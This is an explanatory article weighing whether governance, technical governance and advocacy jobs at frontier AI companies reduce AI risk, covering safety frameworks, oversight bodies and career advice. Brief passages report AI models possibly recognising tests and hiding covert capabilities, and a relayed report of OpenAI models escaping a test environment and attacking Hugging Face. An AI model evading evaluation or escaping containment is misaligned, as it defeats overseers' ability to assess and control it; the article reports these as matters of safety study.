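# Governance research, technical governance and advocacy jobs inside AI companies, and whether they reduce AI risk

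## Governance jobs inside AI companies

People in governance jobs inside AI companies work on the rules for building and releasing advanced AI. Some study which rules would work. Others write the company's own safety rules and run the tests those rules rely on, or lobby governments for or against laws. Their employers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who worry about catastrophe from AI disagree about whether anyone should take these jobs. Some rank them among the best ways to reduce the risk. Some think they do more harm than good because the same companies are speeding up AI development, and others think they matter only where someone outside the company can check the work.

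The stated purpose of the work is to limit the chance and scale of severe harm from AI, through what companies train, release and secure and through what the law requires of them. Companies define "severe" differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, counts as severe more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident to which a model materially contributed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on much larger harms, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic also concedes that no developer can contain the risk alone, since a company that pauses while less careful rivals continue may leave the world less safe. It therefore keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless and a longer list of what it thinks the whole industry should do,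 and it names policy advocacy as one way to move the industry toward the longer list.

### Three kinds of work

Governance research is the study of which rules, institutions and company practices would reduce the risks of AI. Miles Brundage did this at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Governance researchers typically write policy papers. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage mentions papers on the regulation of frontier AI, on the social effects of language models, and on compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Brundage also advised executives and the board. The teams Brundage led started OpenAI's program of outside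 "red teaming", in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and drove the company's first several system cards, the safety reports published with a model. Papers written in such a job must pass publication review, the company's check on what its staff may publish.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team does more empirical research. It studies how people use Claude, the company's model, and interviews them about it. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described what they wanted from AI and what they feared. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team also uses its findings to improve the model's behavior and the company's products, so its work studying the company overlaps with product development.

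Technical governance is the technical work that informs governance decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported on advertisements for analysts who would work to keep Anthropic's AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. People in such posts help to set capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger protection. A safety framework is the company's written policy on which abilities call for which safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with current tools instead of those from a fixed year, each new generation of models would raise the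 threshold for the next.

Someone on a company's staff has to word its safety thresholds, and a few words can determine when heavier safeguards begin. Anthropic wants heavier safeguards once AI dramatically speeds up AI research itself. One of its tests is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. A doubled rate therefore means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

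Staff next test a model and judge whether it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but added that confident answers were getting harder to reach and that the assessment had become more subjective than it would like. Staff then write up the evidence for publication, in a system card or a longer document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, addresses misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) with an argument in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

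Advocacy is the attempt to change law, public policy or industry practice. Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer in 2026 and gave it to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Advocacy teams usually write comments on bills and meet with legislators or their aides, and they sometimes draft legislation. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than the similar Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden. Chief executives also do advocacy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described alongside them the steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

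In practice the three kinds of work overlap. For example, under Anthropic's plan for models that could help experts invent new biological weapons, staff are to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat early, and take those recommendations to policymakers.

### Who advises and who decides

Governance researchers and testers rarely make the final decision about a model. At OpenAI, their evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and it can advise approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership then decides. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, it may reject the group's advice,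 and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its decisions.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, and covers safety and security at both. Zico Kolter chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. In his government post, Christiano will take no part in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI. The committee's role in individual launches dates from OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, which promised a framework with defined success criteria for launches, subject to the committee's approval. The legal department runs the process for changing the framework that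 OpenAI uses for legal compliance. The Safety Advisory Group and several named executives may propose changes, and the committee receives material changes "for oversight".

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. The policy does not name the officer. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

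The trust is a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because this legal form does not make directors answerable to the public for how they strike that balance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. That seat had belonged to Cuéllar, who had moved from the trust, which elects most of the board, to the management that the board supervises.

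The trust's main power is over who sits on Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. It does not decide on releases. A vacancy can also leave the directors it elects without a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, loops (2026) counted seven board seats before the listing, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive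 entitled to break a tie.

At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, works alongside it. Two other councils have advisory roles. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, checks research and projects against Google's AI principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies extreme risks and works by "making recommendations on safety measures" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

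The governance section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions none of these bodies. Its single paragraph refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not specify who can stop a release. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and noted how much the framework depends on internal judgment. The criticism is fair, because an employee or regulator who wanted to know whom to persuade would have to look in a different document.

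### Work alongside the companies

Some governance work happens in organizations that companies set up or pay for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is the main place where frontier developers compare safety practices, and OpenAI lists it among the bodies whose feedback can inform its risk assessments. The Partnership on AI, which DeepMind helped to found, also includes academics and charities. Company wealth also supports outside institutions. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI's commercial arm and makes grants in areas including scientific work and resilience to AI. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that will give to philanthropic organizations.

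Executives also spend their own money on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Such donations are advocacy, but executives can make them without any policy researcher knowing.

### Four routes to lower risk

This work could reduce AI risk through company decisions, public law, knowledge, or pressure from staff. A single job may use several of these routes, and each can fail separately.

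Governance staff can reduce risk most directly through company decisions. People who set thresholds or run tests can affect whether and when a model is released, and with what safeguards. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had made one such decision, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The weakness of this route is that staff may advise on a decision without having the authority to make it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may ask for stronger protections before a release, but executives have to agree.

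Public law reaches further than a company's own policy because it also binds competitors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to frameworks that companies had written for themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* explicitly sets the goal of making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Companies' access to lawmakers also allows regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control.

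Knowledge gained inside an AI company can help people outside it. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career advice organization 80,000 Hours points out that staff may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than researchers elsewhere. But a test method or warning is useful to a government or a rival company only if it reaches them. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version.

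Pressure from staff is the least orderly of the four. Employees can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a September 2026 resignation that set off a public argument. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of its policy, to let them report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller firm, but expects protest will often change nothing and may backfire. It advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture.

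## The case for taking these jobs

80,000 Hours published its career review of frontier AI companies in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024. Events in between had made it more worried about these companies, and it wanted to explain why it still thought some people should join them. It expects most jobs at frontier developers to speed up AI, and advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership. The exceptions include some governance research, some advocacy, and designing and running company safety policies. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are probably among the highest-impact anywhere for people who fit them well.

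### The job and the employer

80,000 Hours warns that methods for aligning powerful AI may not scale, that governance structures inside and outside the companies could fail to contain the risks, and that thieves could steal powerful models. Governance staff can reduce risk by strengthening those structures, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Suppose a company will train a dangerous model whoever writes its safety framework. Someone deciding whether to take the job of writing it should compare the company with a good framework to the same company with a worse one, because turning down the job would not stop the company.

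The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), however, he starts from the presumption that a new employee, to a first approximation, strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. He thinks a person's own work can outweigh that, but whether it does has to be judged case by case. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if it did net harm, he would not consider that a decisive reason against working there.

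Carlsmith's presumption fits governance staff better than judging the job separately from the employer, because their work also helps the business. A respected safety framework can help a company win customers and recruit people, including for work that speeds AI up. Carlsmith also worries that when safety-minded people join a company, others trust it more than they should. He published the essay partly to make clear how far his own endorsement went.

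### What people can do from inside

The first argument for working inside an AI company is access. People who design safety policies there have stronger models, more information, and access to the colleagues and systems those policies will govern. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on the risks of advanced AI and works largely on its Responsible Scaling Policy, gave an example in a July 2025 interview, published by 80,000 Hours as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. At a company, he said, he can try out a rough idea for a safety measure, discover a hundred ways in which it breaks, and fix them until the measure is practical enough to use. An outsider could propose the same measure but would have a hard time finding those problems. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest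 funder of 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours also says the jobs are hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, a detailed understanding of the technology and its risks, and sometimes many years of experience. If few people can do a job well, a good applicant has a stronger reason to take it. As evidence that talent is scarce, 80,000 Hours cites the companies' high salaries and fast hiring, but this evidence covers the companies in general, and a shortage of engineers would not prove a shortage of policy analysts. 80,000 Hours also notes that if the work turns out to be harmful, a better employee does more harm.

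People who take these jobs gain experience they can use elsewhere. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* told staff at frontier companies that they had "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It cited Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both did the work 80,000 Hours praises after leaving OpenAI, so their careers are better evidence for the value of having worked at a frontier company than for the value of staying at one.

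The case relies heavily on companies copying each other. 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted. Months before Anthropic published its policy, Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023) described how such copying might work. In his scenario, a leading company promises not to deploy a system that it cannot convincingly show to be safe. Newer companies feel pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments eventually write similar principles into regulations and treaties. Karnofsky thought even a promise with no legal force could help, since managers who wanted to release an unsafe system would have to break it.

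By 2025 Karnofsky was putting more weight on how much safety measures cost companies. He compared them to the pledges to buy only cage-free eggs that campaigners had won from food companies as part of Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Companies agreed quickly because the pledges were cheap, and he estimated that they had kept about half of them, perhaps more. Changing the law would have achieved more, but it was much harder. He wants people at AI companies to find similarly cheap measures, make them practical, and get competitors to adopt them. But he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

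The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless company might still determine the outcome, since a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could choose the model with the fewest safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that good practice would do little if it were confined to Anthropic. But if it spread to the companies with most of the world's AI, he expected their systems to keep the reckless companies' systems in check, much as police generally keep order even though criminals follow fewer rules. His answer is reasonable for threats that careful companies can detect and resist. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, which Wiblin considered the strongest case against it, because a single success could kill enormous numbers of people.

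Companies also influence governments. 80,000 Hours has the impression that they were instrumental in bringing about the US executive order on safe AI, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. But Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that AI companies generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, although relationships with policymakers could be useful. Two years later he declined to judge whether Anthropic should campaign harder for strict rules, and left that question to its policy team. He defended its decision not to endorse a licensing system for AI, which he thought would have damaged the company's credibility without producing a law. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company withholds support for tactical reasons like these or because it does not want the law.

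Companies can follow some of Karnofsky's recommendations without waiting for a competitor or a government to act. A company can publish what it learns about how its models behave and how people use them. He expects new evidence of danger to build more political will than further warnings would. A company can also decide in advance when it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would tell if it believed a model was dangerous, and who would make the decision. Karnofsky wanted companies to choose investors and employees who would accept such decisions even if they reduced profits. When a company makes a supposedly public-spirited choice, he asks whether a wish to succeed commercially could also explain it. By that test, a framework that has never required its company to give anything up is weak evidence of good intentions.

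### Ten people at a careless company

Most of this assumes an employer that takes the risks at least somewhat seriously. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considers a company that is in a hurry and only pays lip service to AI risk, but has ten employees who are really worried that its models will act against human interests. They have little political capital. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them, so their proposals must require few resources and barely disturb anyone else's work.

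Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially: "Ten is much better than zero." He would like every major developer to have at least a few such staff, and the far larger number of concerned people outside to produce research that those few can use. He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on the person's skills. He says Anthropic is an exception because so many people there would already try to put reasonable measures in place that one more adds much less.

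Commenters on the essay doubted that the ten would get much done. One, citing experience at Google, argued that almost nothing useful can be done without disturbing other people's work, since even finding out what is going on in a large company means bothering people. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, but the same commenter estimated perhaps 0.3%. Ten people among about a thousand researchers would have a 1% share, which the commenter lowered because the company would value their work less than other research. Others warned that managers might keep the group away from important projects or stop hiring people like them.

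These objections are more serious for governance staff than for the safety researchers Shlegeris mainly has in mind. A capability threshold matters only if it sometimes makes a colleague run another test or postpone a release, which is the kind of disturbance the ten must avoid. They would be freer to collect evidence of danger, which Shlegeris also recommends, if the company let them show it to anyone.

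### Joining the most careful company

In the interview, Karnofsky largely disagreed with Shlegeris's essay. Of every ten talented people who care about safety, he would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they can find and only one or two to a company that needs them more. He argued that people do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that if most of the best people went to the least responsible companies, being responsible would no longer help a company recruit. He also said that when safety staff leave, companies tend to replace them with people from the teams that make models more powerful. A safety-minded recruit to a careless company might therefore just free one of those people to return to their old job. In Karnofsky's experience, people who went where they were needed more have tended to be disappointed.

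Shlegeris and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to, since Shlegeris is concerned with the first few people at each company and Karnofsky with where most of the others should go. Wiblin suggested first placing a minimum number of people at every company. But Karnofsky's advice also favors his employer, Anthropic. Wiblin put the Karnofsky family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said people should not simply trust him.

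Karnofsky also responded to people who think it is wrong to join the race at all. He said in 2025 that too many competitors wanted to race, whereas these critics tend to assume that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. If everyone who shared his fears left the field, he expected progress to slow slightly, which he would welcome, but he thought the world would be worse off overall.

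Carlsmith is more troubled by the company he joined. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with current knowledge. Some people who agree with him conclude that they should work to restrain AI companies from outside. Carlsmith is not convinced that working outside is generally better, since a company can support restraint by showing others how to test for danger, sharing evidence credibly and backing good regulation. In a footnote, however, he says he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would significantly hurt its commercial success. This is a large concession, because rules strict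 enough to hold back frontier developers would probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal.

### The reservations

80,000 Hours recommends governance jobs and thinks that governance staff often do useful work. But it warns readers about conflicts of interest, because companies are helping to shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. Staff who own shares in their company also have a personal stake in those rules, and governments and independent evaluators may later hesitate to hire someone who still holds shares.

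Some people 80,000 Hours consulted also warned that employees may come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them, without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them before. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. As a precaution, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write what he wanted.

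80,000 Hours treats any influence on company culture as a bonus for someone who has other good reasons to take the job. It suggests spending almost all working time on the job itself, because colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. Someone who argues badly for caution can leave colleagues thinking the case for it is weak.

Expert opinion does not settle the matter. 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it considers knowledgeable. For the first, it asked 22 people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Such jobs are harder to justify than governance work. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies, which differ widely. One respondent thought it unacceptable to publish advances or attract more people to the field while nobody had a plan for surviving AI. Another noted that a major machine learning conference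 had about 6,000 authors in 2021, and argued that one more researcher would hardly speed up progress and could do more good by gaining influence. A third would take a very senior job advancing AI in order to lobby for safety from within, but not a junior one. The 11 replies came from people chosen partly for their range of views, so they show that informed people disagree but not which side has more support.

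The people making this case are also connected to one another. Karnofsky co-founded the organization that funds 80,000 Hours and employed Carlsmith, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

### Premises that evidence can test

Several of the premises are factual claims that can be tested. For the premise about access, researchers can compare what governance staff see with what outside assessors receive, and check how much of it staff may pass on. If the jobs are hard to fill, they should stay open for a long time, and staff records would show whether companies replace departing safety staff with people who had been making models more powerful. The dates and wording of safety frameworks can show whether one company followed another, although two companies may write similar rules because they expect the same law. To test influence on governments,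 researchers can compare what companies asked for, publicly and privately, with what legislators then changed. Showing that staff can affect company decisions requires cases in which their advice delayed a release or strengthened its safeguards even though this put the company at a real disadvantage.

Other premises are partly matters of judgment. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how much harm a slightly faster race does, or whether it is right to work for a company they think could cause a catastrophe.

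## The case against them

Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI advise anyone who asks against working at a frontier developer in any role. They think most safety work inside these companies either helps to sell the next model or gives the company an excuse for building it. They don't object to governance work itself. Some of them consider policy and technical governance the most urgent work in the field, and want people to do it at think tanks, in government or at independent testing groups.

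Four arguments support this advice, and they depend on different facts. The acceleration argument is that any competent employee helps the company succeed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. The legitimacy argument is that a respected safety or policy team reassures outsiders without changing what the company builds. The absorption argument is that pay, colleagues and loyalty may change the employee's judgment. The redirection argument is that managers may reassign the work or shut it down.

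### Acceleration

The acceleration argument rests on three premises: frontier developers are trying to build systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe, building them later would leave more time to learn how, and the good an employee does from inside is too small to make up for the time lost.

80,000 Hours calls the basic argument "very powerful", which is why it generally advises against most jobs at these companies. Governance staff speed up AI less directly than engineers do, but someone who gets a model through its safety review quickly helps the company sell it sooner. A test of whether a model can do AI research also measures an ability the company may want to improve. Safety work has sped up the field before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an alignment technique that also made chatbots much easier to sell.

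80,000 Hours replies that jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk speed up AI less than most jobs do, and that some could slow it down. This is a good defense of someone whose tests can postpone a release, but not of a lobbyist who wins lighter rules for the company.

A more common reply is that someone else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this weak, because the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up would have. The reply also leaves little reason to take the job, since a runner-up who would do the same harm would presumably do the same good.

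*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* is a LessWrong essay by someone about to join a frontier developer's safety team. One commenter offered a better version of the argument for taking such a job. If a worried applicant turns the job down, the company hires someone less worried, and the applicant looks for a grant to do safety work elsewhere. If grants are scarce, either the applicant or someone else who cares about safety ends up without one. But another commenter referred to "the current abundance of funding", and if that is right, the applicant can probably do safety work without the company.

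Going slower might also backfire. If the world keeps adding chips while research slows, later advances could run on far more computing power, and AI might then improve too fast for society to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but notes that OpenAI argued for developing AI quickly so that society could adapt gradually, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to expand computing power. OpenAI's argument for hurrying is weaker if the company is helping to create the surplus of chips.

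The most important reply is that a careful company at the frontier may attract researchers, investment and computing power that would otherwise go to a reckless one. Helping the careful company could then reduce risk even if it made powerful AI arrive sooner. This works only if the company is more careful than its rivals, stays that way under commercial pressure, and grows mainly by drawing resources away from them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that one company's progress may instead speed up the others, through leaks, published insights or fear of falling behind.

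Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. OpenAI stayed at the frontier without them, so the immediate result was one more competitor. Anthropic may have made OpenAI more careful, but nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved otherwise. Still, critics can fairly say that a careful company has joined the race without pushing its main rival out of it. A governance researcher at the least careful company cannot defend the job by saying that the employer is more careful than its rivals, and so has to show that the job itself reduces risk.

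### Legitimacy

A safety team reassures regulators, recruits and the public. This does harm if the team changes nothing and the people it reassures would otherwise have demanded more. The argument applies most to governance staff, because outsiders see safety frameworks, system cards and meetings with legislators, while hardly anyone is reassured by the skill of a company's chip engineers.

Researchers raised this concern well before ChatGPT. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on documents, ethnographic fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California. Nearly all named outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. At Silicon Valley workshops, speakers routinely presented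 ethics as a form of self-regulation that would keep government regulation away. One engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Metcalf and colleagues argued that companies were fitting ethics into older habits of thought: that talented engineers can judge any problem, that most problems have a technical fix, and that the market rewards the best solution. They did not think the staff were insincere, but a company with these habits tends to produce a checklist, and completing it can create the impression that the ethical work is finished. They also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, which makes the staff's successes harder to see than their failures.

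Newer work finds similar patterns in what AI companies publish. Zou, Lima and De (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analyzed leading companies' public statements about safety and concluded that the language strengthens the companies' legitimacy. Their analysis cannot show whether the statements persuaded any regulator or recruit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that frontier developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results, which is a reason to doubt such statements.

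In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcount alone proves little, since a small team with real authority could still change a product, but it is useful to compare with a company's public statements.

One LessWrong commenter doubted that companies need catastrophic-risk researchers for public relations, arguing that most people find the subject strange and that a company can win goodwill more easily with other safety work. Another replied that people who worry about catastrophe have influence and include many good engineers, so a company that seems to share their fears will find it easier to hire them.

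A better reply is that the reassurance may be deserved. If a team's tests lead to stronger safeguards, outsiders are right to trust the company more. Voluntary policies also don't necessarily make governments do less. GovAI traced some laws to company frameworks, and the legislators behind those laws treated the voluntary rules as a starting point. They might have written stricter laws, though, if the companies had not supplied the model.

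### Absorption

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned about absorption, in which people who take these jobs change their minds without hearing a new argument. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. The critic has to assume that such changes are big enough to affect the work and that they usually lead people away from the truth.

Companies often structure pay to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees leave later than they think they should. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith promised to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, since he could lose a huge sum if his own work suggested that further training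 or deployment was unsafe. The same question applies to anyone who judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Paying such staff without shares would remove part of the problem, but they would still have an interest in keeping a well-paid job.

Social pressure is harder to measure. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says its author expected the new job to change their views slowly, perhaps without their noticing, though the change might be an improvement if their colleagues knew better. One commenter thought such influence was certain, but argued that a persuasive newcomer also makes colleagues take the risks more seriously. This is possible, especially on a small team, but across a whole company one newcomer has to influence hundreds of people who also influence one another.

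Interviews with ethics staff describe a milder kind of absorption, in which people keep their values but ask for less. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) found that ethics staff often limited themselves to what they thought the market would allow. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One, whom they call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help make a better product. That approach is sensible when safety and quality coincide, but it gives her no argument for abandoning a product when that is the safer decision.

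Alex Turner, a research scientist, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after failing to stop it from selling AI to the military without the restrictions he wanted. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he wrote that what hurt most was watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing. His account is consistent with absorption, but people also keep quiet because they are afraid, disagree, or think a private conversation will achieve more.

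Some staff do not adopt their company's view. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among people whose ethical standards conflict with their organization's incentives. Someone who had adopted the company's view would not feel that strain. But if the most strained employees are the most likely to leave, those who remain may be the ones who share the company's view.

Any employee can come to share the company's outlook and stop worrying about risk, but this does more damage in governance jobs because they depend on judgment. An assessor who stops worrying may approve a model too early, while an engineer may write the same code as before.

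### Redirection

Managers control the budgets, deadlines and reporting lines of the people who are supposed to restrain them. The redirection argument holds only if managers use this control when safety work gets in the way, and if nobody outside the company can restore what they take away.

Ali and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this happened at technology companies a few years ago. Three of the four researchers were at Stanford University and one, Andrew Smart, was at Google Research. Besides the 25 interviews, they spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They approached more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may lean toward people who felt free to talk. It is also too small to show how common each problem was.

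Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but problems arose when the staff's advice threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker said sometimes no vice president would defend the team if it held up someone else's product. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive. Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefit of preventing harm was hard to quantify.

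Frequent reorganizations made this worse, because ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Such frequent changes can unintentionally undo an ethics worker's influence.

In 2024 several senior people left OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. They cited a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

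*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

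Such a change can be an improvement. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study did better when they joined a project early, and a specialist who sits with the researchers has more chances to join early. But a specialist in biological risk may not notice a danger that combines biology with hacking, so someone still needs the time and authority to assess the model as a whole. Keeping the old team matters less than whether OpenAI's arrangement gives someone that time and authority.

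When a company redirects an employee from risk-reducing work, the job usually becomes useless rather than harmful. The exception is when managers move the employee to work that makes models more powerful and the employee stays, because the acceleration argument then applies in full. Redirection can begin during hiring; 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles. An employee who has savings and is willing to quit can refuse the new work, but the company can still drop the old work.

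### Whether the old findings still hold

The early interview studies predate the current race to build frontier AI, and the profession has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. In the early studies, tests for unfair treatment of different groups often depended on one determined employee or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs and routine testing, and some companies now count good documentation toward employees' performance targets.

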